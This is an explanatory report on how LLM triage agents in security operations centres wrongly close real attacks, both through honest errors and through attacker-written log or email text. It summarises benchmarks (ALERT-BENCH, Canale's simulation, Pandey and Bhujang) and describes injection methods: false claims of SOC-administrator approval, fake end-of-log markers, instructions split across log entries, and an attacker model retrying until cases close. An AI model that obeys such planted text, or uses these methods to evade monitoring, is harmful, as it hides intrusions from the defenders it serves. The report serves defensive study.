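# How manipulated AI security agents falsely close or downgrade incidents, and how such closures can be detected

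## Security cases, triage agents and the right to close

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, accounts and email for signs of attack. Its detection tools raise more warnings than its analysts can read, and most turn out to be harmless. Since 2025, vendors have offered triage agents, which are language-model systems that read the warnings first, investigate them and decide whether to close each one or pass it to a person. Some products let the agent enter that decision in the organisation's records before anyone has checked it.

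An attacker has an interest in that decision and some influence over it, because the attacker wrote much of what the agent reads, such as the body of a phishing email or a command run on a compromised server. If this text can make the agent close the case, the attack continues while the record shows an investigation that found nothing. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from simulations and laboratory tests, not from real intrusions.

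### From alert to closed case

Suppose an employee reports a suspicious email about an overdue invoice in Outlook. Microsoft Defender, a suite of security tools that covers the company's email and machines, raises an alert, a warning of possible malicious activity. Defender files the alert in a case (Microsoft calls it an "incident"), a record that groups one or more alerts for investigation. If three colleagues report the same email, their alerts may end up in the same case.

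A few fields in the case determine what happens next. Severity ranks how urgent the case is, which largely determines how soon someone opens it when the queue is long. Status shows whether the case is new, in progress or resolved. Classification records the finding as a true positive, a false positive or expected activity. A true positive is a real attack, and a false positive is something harmless that the tool mistook for an attack. Expected activity is something the tool identified correctly but the organisation had approved, such as a hired penetration tester running an attack tool on a server. The resolution note records why the case was closed.

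An ordinary ending for the invoice email case would be "resolved, false positive", with a note that the sender is a known supplier and the link leads to the supplier's own site. The case then leaves the queue, and nobody opens it again unless a later alert or an audit gives them a reason to. If the email was phishing and no other alert about it stays open, the company has a lost attack, which its tools (or in this example its employee) caught but no analyst will see.

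Two other kinds of software support work on cases. A SIEM (security information and event management system) collects and searches an organisation's security logs. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform runs automated response steps and often holds the cases. The boundary between them is fading. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced that case management and automated playbooks were generally available inside Defender, with the full range of SIEM functions in preview for eligible customers. One product can then hold the evidence, the verdict and the record.

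Security tools closed alerts automatically before language models existed. Microsoft Defender has "tuning rules" that resolve alerts on fixed conditions, including a built-in rule for user-reported emails. In its documentation of the Security Alert Triage Agent, Microsoft tells customers to switch off such rules for any alerts they want the agent to handle, because the agent skips alerts that a rule has already resolved. The agent may therefore be replacing a rule rather than a careful analyst. But while a rule applies conditions that someone set in advance, the agent closes alerts based on its reading of the evidence. This is the product's appeal, but it also means that the wording of the evidence can affect whether the agent closes an alert.

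### Advising, proposing, writing

The damage a bad verdict can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do with it. At the lowest level of authority, the agent only advises an analyst, who makes any changes to the case. One level up, it proposes a change that takes effect when a person approves it. At the highest level, it changes the case itself, and a person reviews the change afterwards, if at all.

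Inspira Enterprise (2026), a security company that sells agents through Microsoft's store, describes a product at the advisory level. Its Initial Triage Agent works on cases from Defender and from Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, and returns verdicts, confidence scores, the reasoning behind the classification, attack timelines and recommended actions. The press release does not list changes to the case among these outputs. The agent runs in Security Copilot, Microsoft's platform for such agents. According to Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents*, a Global Administrator (a highly privileged role in a Microsoft environment) must approve the permissions of any partner-built agent that draws on Defender or Sentinel data. The administrator gives this approval during setup, and it covers the agent's access but does not check its individual verdicts.

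Sorting alerts is a less clear case. Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure IRM Alert Triage Agent* describes an agent for insider risk, meaning harm from an organisation's own staff. The agent sorts alerts into bins such as "Less Urgent", replacing the analyst who would have opened each one and judged its severity. Formally this looks like advice, but if a team never gets to the lower bins, it comes close to a decision not to investigate the alerts in them.

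Vendors like to present their agents as working at the middle level. Perception, a Microsoft system of cooperating security agents, became generally available in November 2026, and *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) lists four defensive "blue team" agents in the release. Microsoft promises on its product page that customers "approve high-impact actions". Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* adds that security teams decide which actions need approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* likens Perception to Google's AI Threat Defense platform because both divide the work among red, blue and green agents. This similarity does not show whether Google's agents may close an alert on their own.

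Microsoft's examples of high-impact actions include isolating a device and containing an account, which can stop somebody's work if the agent gets them wrong. Closing an alert interrupts nobody, but it is the action an intruder would most like the agent to take. A customer who requires approval only for disruptive actions will reasonably let the agent close alerts without it.

### What Microsoft's triage agents do unaided

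Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, which entered public preview in August 2025, shows this split within a single workflow. It starts automatically when a user reports a suspicious email and Defender creates an alert. It examines the message text, opens links and files in an isolated environment, looks at screenshots, and consults threat intelligence and other security data. cristinadagamah (2025) reports in *Announcing Public Preview*, a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, that more than 90% of reported emails in most organisations are false positives, which the agent resolves automatically. Analysts must approve steps to clean up after a real attack. The agent therefore has the highest level of authority for closing alerts and the middle level for remediation.

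The 90% figure comes from a vendor but is plausible. If it holds, a company whose staff report 1,000 emails should expect more than 900 to be closed without an analyst looking at them first. Because such closures would be routine, a wrong one would not stand out merely because the case was closed.

The successor is the Security Alert Triage Agent, which Microsoft describes as the same agent with a wider remit. According to documentation from May 2026, it handles reported emails as a finished feature, and more than fifty kinds of cloud alert and three kinds of identity alert in preview. The preview alerts include a potential reverse shell (a connection that gives an outsider control of a machine), possible log tampering, and the compromise of an account after a password spray, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords against many accounts.

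The agent assigns every supported alert to itself and tags the case. If it judges the alert a false alarm, it classifies the alert as a false positive and resolves it. If it judges the alert malicious, it classifies it as a true positive and leaves the case open for an analyst. Either way, it attaches an explanation and a diagram of its steps. Microsoft's marketplace listing, *Security Alert Triage Agent*, likewise describes an agent that "autonomously classifies and resolves alerts".

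In this design, analysts routinely see the agent's false alarms but not the attacks it misses. An analyst opens any case the agent classifies as an attack and can see if it is only a newsletter. But when the agent mistakes an attack for a newsletter, the case leaves the queue, and the error can be caught only if someone decides to look at a case marked as finished. Analysts can find these cases by filtering for the agent's tag, then read its reasoning and change the classification. For emails, they can also turn a correction into a "lesson" that the agent applies to similar alerts later.

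The agent needs an identity for this work, and Microsoft offers two kinds. The recommended one is an Agent ID, an account that Microsoft's directory service creates specifically for AI agents. The alternative is an existing user account, whose access the agent inherits. Microsoft notes that this option does not work with its tools for temporary privileges, because they do not support long-running background work. The account's rights are therefore always active. A separate identity also lets investigators filter the queue by the agent's name and tell its actions from a colleague's.

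The "Alerts (manage)" permission gives the agent the power to close alerts. Microsoft explains in the older agent's documentation that the agent uses this permission to classify an alert and to watch the alert's state so that nothing overrides its status. The other permissions give read access to basic security data, to Security Copilot and, for email alerts, to message metadata and content. In June 2026 Microsoft narrowed the email access from all emails to those associated with alerts, as Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender XDR Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records. This sensible change limits how much private mail a misbehaving agent could see, but it does little to prevent false closures, because the email an attacker would use to influence the verdict is associated with an alert and the agent still reads it.

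Two of Microsoft's performance figures do not show how often its triage agents close real attacks by mistake. At the RSA security conference in 2026 Microsoft (2026) claimed that its phishing agent identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone. This compares only the number of attacks found, so an agent that reads every report could beat a team that reads a fraction of them and still close a fair number of real attacks. In November Microsoft (2026) claimed that Perception's Triage Agent can handle about 80% of alerts in a typical Defender queue, which measures coverage rather than accuracy. (Perception's agent is probably the same software as the phishing agent or developed from it, since Microsoft describes Perception as including all its security agents.) The 80% figure does show that a feature that began with one alert type now reaches most of the queue.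 Customers can also have it start automatically, before an analyst has opened anything.

### Why the agent has to read the attacker's words

Indirect prompt injection means putting text meant to change a model's behaviour in data the model will later read. The attacker doesn't need access to the model. In a standard example, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also uses, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve the candidate.

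Most software can reduce this danger by keeping strangers' text away from the model, but a triage agent has to read that text to do its job. It has to read an email to tell whether it is phishing or a real invoice, and decode an encoded command on a server to judge whether it is an attack. It also has to read the name of a suspicious inbox rule and the user agent, the label a browser or script uses to identify itself to a website. These attacker-writable fields, meaning log or email fields whose content the attacker chooses, are often the best evidence available.

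Malware authors already plant prompt injections so that AI-powered analysis tools declare a malicious sample benign, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*. This false verdict is one step short of a wrongly closed case. The article also quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who says that once a system puts untrusted data into a model's query, that data influences the output. His point also applies to a cover story, which is false but plausible context that contains no instruction. For instance, a command line that makes an attack look like a scheduled backup can mislead the model as it might mislead a tired analyst.

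### The confused deputy

On 8 December 2025 the NCSC published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, its technical director for platforms research, explains why this weakness is hard to fix. The article compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Developers largely solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix in advance what is command and what is data, so the database never treats data as a command. A language model has no such division. It receives all its input as one run of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the untrusted text and training the model to give it less weight, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way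 parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection.

He proposes to think of the model as a confused deputy instead. The term describes a program that is tricked into using its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so its owners have to limit the damage its confusion can cause. He suggests judging the worst case by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

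The sender of a phishing email has no account in the victim's Defender and cannot resolve an alert, but the triage agent can. If the email manipulates the agent, the sender can in effect use the agent's "Alerts (manage)" permission, and the system records an authorised identity performing a routine, permitted action. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* reports a related warning from Microsoft that poisoned tool descriptions can steer an authorised agent through apparently legitimate tool calls. Access control does not stop either attack, because the agent stays within its permissions.

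The confused deputy analogy fits instructions hidden in the data better than it fits cover stories. An agent that accepts a false story about a backup job has misjudged the evidence, rather than treated the attacker's commands as legitimate. This makes little difference to the attacker, who exploits the agent's permissions either way. It matters for defence, though, because a filter that looks for commands in the data would find nothing in a well-made cover story.

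David C relays a proposal, from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Applied strictly, this would stop agents from closing almost any of the alerts that matter here on their own, because an agent that has just read a stranger's email could no more resolve an alert than the stranger could. It would also remove much of what customers are paying for, if nine in ten reports are false alarms that the agent now clears by itself. David C recommends a less strict approach, which is to constrain the model's actions with fixed safeguards outside it and to accept that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

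Agents will close some real attacks through honest mistakes, in which they misread evidence that no attacker had arranged. In an induced closure, the attacker caused the result by influencing the agent. The difference matters when the victim later discovers the attack, because an honest mistake calls for better data or a better model, while an induced closure means that someone has a method that will probably work again and that other closed cases may need reopening.

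When an agent closes the case of a real attack, the case looks much the same whether the agent made a mistake or was manipulated. Either way, it is marked resolved and a false positive, with a fluent note. Microsoft keeps the agent's reasoning as a decision tree in Defender and records its decisions and actions in the audit logs of Purview, its compliance product. But the reasoning comes from the same model that read the attacker's text. David C advises logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. Can these records show whether someone manipulated the agent into closing the case?

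## How often agents close real attacks without being attacked

Agents sometimes close real attacks even when nobody is trying to influence them. Published error rates range from about 3% of attacks, in one company's test of its own agent, to 70% of attack alerts in a university-led study. A single wrong closure would strongly suggest manipulation if these mistakes were very rare, but at the higher published rates it is only weak evidence.

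### Five ways to investigate the same alerts

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built the benchmark ALERT-BENCH to measure these errors. They replayed four days of public computer and network logs, in which the attack events are labeled, through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. Wazuh raised alerts on both the attack and ordinary activity, as it would in a real company. The logs date from 2022, before triage agents were on the market, so nobody wrote the text in them to fool one. Any agent that closed an attack alert therefore made the mistake without being manipulated.

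The agent received each alert and had access to the SIEM. It could look up related alerts, follow an IP address or user name through the logs, count alerts over time and search for unusual patterns. It then had to dismiss the alert or escalate it to an analyst, and give a reason.

The sample contained 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all with the same search tools and the same model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

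| Method | How the agent works | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | about 51% |
| ReAct | Searches step by step, with each result guiding the next search | about 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 54.2% |
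| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions and revises its verdict | 70.2% |

(The two approximate figures follow from other counts in the paper.) The simplest method missed the fewest attack alerts and used the fewest tokens, about 5,000 per alert. Chain-of-Verification, which missed the most, used more than 33,000.

The five methods often missed different attack alerts. At least one method caught 199 of the 225, but the best single method caught 134, and only 32 were caught by all five. The agents could therefore have found the evidence needed to catch most of these alerts, and the outcome depended on how they searched for it and weighed it. Some of the variation may also be chance, since each method handled each alert only once. Attack alerts that looked exactly like harmless ones explain very few of the misses, because only three of the 225 had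 an otherwise identical log line among the normal activity.

The mix of attacks limits how well these percentages generalize. Two detection rules, both triggered by failed web requests, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. In this sample, escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The agents could not have known this, because each investigation started from a single alert.

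Nearly all of these alerts came from scanning, in which an attacker requests many web addresses to find hidden folders or a vulnerable WordPress plugin. Scans are so common that many security teams would knowingly ignore some of them. Only two came from the later step of gaining higher privileges on a machine. So the study measures how agents treat the early signs of an attack, and its miss rates may not hold for stolen accounts or ransomware.

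### Why the agents dismissed attacks

Tsegai and colleagues examined the records of all 6,235 investigations to see how the agents reached their verdicts. The behaviour most closely tied to missed attacks was treating an empty search as proof that the alert was harmless. An empty search only shows that nothing matched that query in that period, and the agent may have picked the wrong search term or too short a period. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

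Searching for longer did not reliably help. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. ReAct and Direct-Prompt made similar decisions once both had found records, but ReAct more often ended up with no records.

Dismissing an alert after finding no records is usually correct. Across the five methods, 1,148 investigations found no records and ended in a dismissal, and 937 of those dismissals were correct. The proportion would be higher in a real queue, where attacks would make up far less than this sample's 18%. This shortcut also explains only some of the errors. Of the 602 investigations that missed an attack, 211 had found no records. In the rest, nearly two thirds, the agent found records and dismissed the alert anyway. Some of the link between finding no records and missing attacks may also arise because alerts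 with few related records are harder to judge.

A more careful design can reduce the problem. The same authors' redesigned agent, AIDA, missed 3.1% of the attack alerts in the main test. But in a second scenario, AIDA searched for a web path that a scan had requested only once, found nothing except the original alert, and dismissed the alert.

Having the agent check its own work introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 correct ones wrong. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had retrieved nothing new, so it was reinterpreting evidence it had already read.

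Self-Refine's review mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised false alarms from 8 to 65 and wasted analysts' time but hid few attacks. Chain-of-Verification's review was much more dangerous because it reduced the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67.

The agents also investigated no harder before closing an alert than before escalating it. The average number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most 25%, and four of the five methods had found less before a dismissal. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before dismissing and 1.24 before escalating. A careful agent should look further before closing an alert, because wrong dismissals are harder to notice than wrong escalations. This is probably a missing safeguard, since none of the five methods required stronger evidence for closing an alert.

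### When a closed alert becomes a lost attack

One attack often raises several alerts, so closing one alert doesn't necessarily hide the attack. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) therefore counts closed attack alerts separately from lost attacks. A detected attack counts as lost only when none of its alerts stays open.

In ALERT-BENCH, Chain-of-Verification, the worst of the five methods, dismissed 158 attack alerts but escalated 67 others from the same campaign. An analyst who followed up on those 67 would have learned of the attack, so by Canale's measure even this method did not lose it. But if an attack raises only one alert, dismissing that alert is enough to lose the attack.

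Canale's study, a single-author preprint from November 2026, simulates a company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The company has 200 employees and 343 devices, and logs about 415,000 events a day. Canale injects 26 types of attack, including stolen sessions, malicious insiders and the copying of AI model weights. The simulation also contains harmless activity that resembles these attacks. For example, an on-call engineer may use emergency access to fix an outage, while a malicious insider uses the same access when there is no outage.

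Detection software combines weak signals about the same person, device or service into an alert. The model then receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as the person's role and usual working hours. It labels the alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gives a confidence score. A "benign" label with a score of at least 0.7 closes the alert.

The main triage test covered two simulated days, with 73 attacks on the company after the software's initial learning period. The detection stage caught 39 of them. The other 34 never raised an alert, so no triage agent could have affected how they were handled. In 59 of the scored alerts, the model was shown at least one event from an attack.

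| Triage of every alert | False alarms per day | Attack alerts closed | Lost attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | none | none |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but the smaller one also removed 44% of the detected attacks and the larger one 31%. No attacker had planted text to influence these verdicts. Gemini 4 is much newer than the GPT-4.1 used in ALERT-BENCH, so these mistakes are not limited to outdated models, although Canale ran Gemini 4 with little reasoning effort.

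When Gemini 4 investigated with search tools instead of being handed the evidence, losses fell to 9 of 39, but 9.3 false alarms a day remained. Without background details about people, devices and services, analysts working behind flash-lite would have seen 21% of all attacks instead of 30%, with no fewer false alarms. This fits the example of the on-call engineer, where the events look alike and only the context distinguishes an approved action from an attack.

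The models' errors came from drawing the wrong conclusion from genuine evidence. Canale found no answer that cited an event missing from the material the model had read, and on real attacks more than half of the cited events belonged to the attack. Every statement in a resolution note written after such a mistake could therefore be true.

These percentages are rough. With 12 of 39 attacks lost, a standard 95% interval runs from about 19% to 46%, and it doesn't account for how a simulation may differ from a real company. Canale's two-day simulations contain about 49 attacks a day, far more than a company of 200 employees would normally face, and they keep a better record of what happened than most companies have. The prompt and the mix of harmless look-alikes also affect the result. The simulation is better evidence that a model can lose many attacks while clearing false alarms than of how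 many a particular product loses.

### A lower error rate, and a human comparison

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) reports far fewer mistakes. A team at Amazon Web Services re-enacted attacks in controlled cloud accounts, using 129 patterns from real incidents, and had its own agent investigate them. The agent missed 14 of 475 attacks (just under 3%). It also dismissed only 73.4% of the harmless cases, so it closed alerts less readily than Canale's models.

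That readiness probably accounts for some of the gap. An agent can avoid missing attacks by escalating whenever it is unsure, and Begimher and colleagues deliberately weight detection much more heavily than false alarms in their combined score. The studies also differ in their attacks and available evidence. Because the team built both the agent and the test, one would want an independent result before assuming that other agents, or even this one in a customer's network, would do as well.

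Begimher and colleagues put the detection rate of experienced human analysts at 85–90%, but they attribute this to operational data and cite no published study. Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides a firmer comparison. It tested professional analysts on emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, and the 52 analysts in the control group, who worked without AI, caught 79% of the malicious ones.

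Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent made no errors on the trial's 93 emails, but only 11 of them were malicious. For the experiment, Bono altered some of the agent's verdicts to imitate an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails. Bono writes that this figure is close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large random samples. By those measurements, the agent misses phishing about as often as the human analysts did.

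In Bono's random sample from live operations, about 12% of the reported emails were malicious. At that rate, 1,000 reported emails would include about 119 malicious ones, and an agent that catches 80% of them would wrongly close about 24. These figures predate the product's general release, and Microsoft may have improved it since.

An agent with this error rate may be no worse than the people it replaces, especially if they never had time to read every report. But its mistakes may be more predictable, because copies of one agent may all fail on the same email, while fifty-two analysts will make somewhat different errors. Canale got identical verdicts on all 169 alerts in a repeated run, although Gemini 4 was not always as consistent elsewhere in the study.

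Phishing emails are only one kind of alert. Neither ALERT-BENCH nor Canale's simulation includes results from human analysts on the same alerts, so it is unclear whether people would have missed fewer of those attacks.

### What closure rates and accuracy hide

A closure rate is the share of alerts that an agent closes. It rises whether the agent closes false alarms or real attacks, so a vendor can report a high rate without revealing how many attacks the agent closed. In Canale's test with flash-lite, the share of open alerts that belonged to real attacks rose from 57% to 88%, but 17 detected attacks disappeared from the queue. An analyst would have seen a shorter and much more relevant queue, with no sign that those attacks were missing.

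Overall accuracy has a similar weakness, because most alerts are harmless. In ALERT-BENCH, an agent that closed every alert without reading it would have been right 82% of the time. Direct-Prompt was right about 93% of the time, by the paper's counts, but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The problem grows as attacks become rarer. If 10 of 1,000 alerts come from attacks, and an agent closes four of those 10 along with all 990 harmless alerts, then 99.6% of its closures are correct even though it missed 40% of the attack alerts.

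Even the scores researchers prefer can leave the miss rate unknown. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on investigations from working SOCs, so its data are more realistic than a simulation. The best system reached an F1 score of 0.78 on alerts that needed action. F1 combines the share of such alerts that the agent catches with the share of its escalations that are justified. An agent could score 0.78 by catching every alert that needed action but raising many false alarms, or by raising no false alarms but missing 36% of the alerts that needed action. The paper also reports a "false-positive rate" of 14.2%, but calculates it on alerts that the system had judged to need no action, so it is unclear whether this figure counts false alarms or wrongly dismissed alerts.

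A security team needs to know what share of detected attacks is wrongly closed during triage. Researchers can calculate this share because they know which alerts came from attacks. A company does not know which of its closed cases were real attacks, so someone has to reinvestigate a sample of them to estimate the share.

Bono's trial suggests that the result will depend on what the reviewer sees. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless and gave a plausible reason, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict also missed the attack, compared with 17% of a control group that judged the same kind of email without the verdict.

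## How text written by an attacker changes the verdict

An attacker who wants a case closed can exploit mistakes that agents already make. In laboratory tests, blunt orders to the model often fail, while false claims of authority and plausible explanations work more often. Measured success rates range from 0% to 96%, depending on the model, its instructions and what the researchers counted as success.

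### From a log field to a closed case

Suppose an attacker probes a company's public website for weaknesses. Every web request includes a user agent field, and the attacker can write anything in it. The web server logs this text along with the time, the page requested and the attacker's IP address. The SIEM collects the log, and a detection rule raises an alert about the probing. The triage software then copies the alert and the log entries that triggered it into the model's prompt, below the vendor's instructions. The model reads the prompt as one run of text and writes a verdict. If the verdict is "benign", the software closes the alert.

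An attacker can put text in the log without having an account or breaking into anything, because the log is meant to record suspicious requests. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a single request can carry both the attack and the text meant to excuse it.

LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* shows that an attacker can change a basic fact in a model's summary of a log without editing the log itself. A researcher at the security company put an instruction in the user agent field of a web request, telling the model to report a different source IP address and not mention the change. A model set up as an analyst's assistant then summarised the log with the false address. The instruction also worked when placed in the requested web address, and it worked on a second model when placed in the username of a failed login. LevelBlue does not name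 the models and shows only one answer for each attempt, and neither model had to decide whether to close a case.

In a real company, the attacker's text may be cut or altered before it reaches the agent. A SIEM may truncate long fields or store them in a form that breaks the injected text, and the triage software may pass on only part of what the SIEM holds. The prompt that Canale used, for example, includes at most 400 characters of each event's payload. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, Seymour catalogued the attacker-written fields that survive in a production SIEM and tested which of them can steer an agent.

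Short fields offer limited protection because an attacker can split an instruction across several log entries. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* that such split instructions succeeded 76.4% of the time. A filter that checks one entry at a time misses the instruction because each fragment looks harmless on its own, but the model processes the entries together.

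Logs can also carry text past checks that protect other parts of a system. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a test in which the security firm's testers sent a malicious script to a customer's chatbot. The chatbot neutralised the script in its normal replies. But when the testers asked it to summarise the application log, it loaded the raw script in a browser, which gave them access to other cloud resources. That attack exploited the browser rather than the model's judgement, but text that an attacker plants in a log can also lead an agent to the wrong verdict.

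At least one commercial product had this kind of weakness. According to Conference Intel's talk summary *Read Between The Logs*, text in a user agent could reach Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for cloud customers, through the customers' logs. Google has since fixed the flaw.

### Four kinds of text

Attackers can use several kinds of text to manipulate the verdict. They can directly order the model to disregard its instructions and call the activity harmless. They can pose as someone the model should trust, such as a SOC administrator who has already approved the activity. They can also imitate the format of the system's own messages. For example, an attacker might add a fake end-of-log marker, followed by what looks like a finished verdict, so that the model treats the verdict as already settled.

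A cover story relies only on what the model infers from details such as a program name that suggests an approved repair.

Attackers can combine direct orders with false claims of authority. The false claims that Pandey and Bhujang tested also asked for a benign label.

### Why an official-looking sender helps

Pandey and Bhujang compared direct orders, false authority, format imitation and instructions disguised as encoded data. They generated 200 log entries for each condition, including 120 malicious ones that recorded attacks such as password guessing and SQL injection. They then added one piece of text to each malicious entry, in a randomly chosen field that an attacker could write to.

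Pandey and Bhujang had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, label each entry, summarise it and recommend a response. They ran each of these three tasks without a defence and with three simple ones. The first defence marked the field values as untrusted data. The second added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The third kept the marking but replaced the filter with a fixed list of permitted answers.

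The number before each arrow in the table is the attacker's success rate without a defence. The number after it is the rate with fixed answers, the defence under which attackers had the lowest average success rate.

| Kind of text | Wrong label | Corrupted summary | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
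| Format imitation | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Disguised instruction | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Direct orders never produced a benign label, even without a defence. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that developers have trained models to resist the best-known phrases. Earlier models were much easier to command. A simple simulator that Pandey and Bhujang built from older published results predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time on the labelling task.

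False authority succeeded on 82 of the 120 malicious entries (68%). Marking the fields as untrusted cut that rate to 15%, but it was 22% with the phrase filter and 33% with fixed answers. The difference between 15% and 22% could be chance. The 33% is harder to attribute to chance, and the authors explain it by saying that fixed answers take effect only after the model has read the false claim. A list of permitted answers stops the model from repeating the attacker's words, but the model can still wrongly choose "benign", which has to be on the list.

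Averaged over every kind of text and every task, the attacker's success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. These averages understate the problem because they include direct orders, which rarely worked, and disguised instructions, which never did. An attacker would presumably use the kinds that work. For false authority and format imitation alone, the average fell from about half to just under a quarter.

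All 48 combinations of text, task and defence included injected text, so there is no direct measure of how often gpt-4o-mini would have missed these attacks without it. The conditions with disguised instructions give a rough estimate. The model missed no attacks in them, so it would probably have recognised nearly all of the attacks without injected text, although the odd-looking text may also have made it more suspicious.

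### Why summaries were easier to corrupt

Format imitation corrupted 96% of undefended summaries but only 17% of labels. The model only has to detect the attack to label an entry correctly, but to summarise it, the model must also select which details to include and how much certainty to express, and the attacker's text can influence each of these choices. A fake end-of-log marker suggests that the evidence is complete and that the next line is the conclusion. In one successful attack, gpt-4o-mini described an entry containing an obvious SQL injection as routine traffic.

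Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which gave summaries more ways to fail. On the labelling task, the attacker succeeded only if the model answered "benign". A summary counted as corrupted if it followed the injected instruction, omitted the attack or ended in a benign judgement.

Pandey and Bhujang counted no explicit benign labels in the summaries corrupted by format imitation, and they warn that a monitor looking only for such labels would miss nearly all of these attacks. Their count may be too low, since the summary they quote as an example calls the entry benign. But their warning still applies to summaries that omit the attack. Even when an agent's label is correct, an analyst who reads only its summary may misunderstand the incident.

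These percentages are not reliable estimates for a current product, because they come from one small, old model that judged artificial log entries one at a time without tools. An agent that can search the SIEM might find evidence that contradicts the false claim, but it might also retrieve more of the attacker's text. Pandey and Bhujang expect agents with tools to be more exposed, but they did not test any. Their simulator's failure is another reason for caution about their numbers, because newer models may have learned to resist false authority as gpt-4o-mini had learned to resist direct orders.

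### Fixed text against newer models

Canale tested instruction-like text on two newer models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4, in the simulated company described earlier. The texts included direct orders, a fake tool call and a request to switch off alerting. Canale placed them in fields such as command lines, titles of code changes and staff's written reasons for using emergency access. Canale also paired each case with one that was identical except for the injected text, a comparison that Pandey and Bhujang's test lacked.

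In a first version, half of all writable fields carried such text. Flash-lite saw it in 13 cases and Gemini 4 in seven, and neither closed a case because of it. Canale then filled every writable field in the attacks' own events, which on balance hurt the attacker. Flash-lite closed one case because of the text but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and tended to call the cases malicious instead.

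Even flash-lite's one closure may have been chance. Canale estimates that about 10% of verdicts differed between the paired runs for reasons other than the injected text. An exact repeat of an earlier triage run had changed no verdicts, so these differences probably come from small variations in what the model read. Anyone comparing two verdicts to test whether a piece of text mattered has to allow for them.

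Other tests of fixed text found much higher success rates. Karanjai and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, a fifth of which contained hostile text. Without defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Combining input filtering, stricter instructions and output checks reduced the success rate to 8.4%. The 83.4% average covers four goals (hiding activity, inventing false alarms, extracting information and taking over the model's output), so it is not an estimate of how often a model would close a real case.

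Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* found a much lower rate, 16.1%, across 2,250 runs in which five open-source models summarised security logs containing injected text.

The choice of model accounts for some of this spread. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as debugging agents, which read cloud logs and run commands to fix problems. When their instructions allowed them to act, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none of the commands planted in the logs, while Llama 3.3 70B ran 86.2%. An instruction not to carry out fixes stopped most models completely, but Llama still ran 30%. These percentages don't transfer to triage, because running a command is different from closing a case. But if triage agents differ as much, a vendor could considerably change a customer's exposure just by replacing the model inside its product.

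### An attacker who tries again

Fixed text is a weak test because a real attacker can change whatever fails. Canale therefore used a second language model to write text for the fields an attacker controls. The model received only the resulting verdict and tried again if the case stayed open. It could also choose the name and location of the attacker's program and the user agent in the attacker's web requests.

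The test used 46 attack cases with at least one writable field. The triage model had already closed some of them before the attacker added any text.

| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without injected text | 19 | 4 |
| Cases left to attack | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one try | 22% | 17% |
| Closed within four tries | 37% | 17% |
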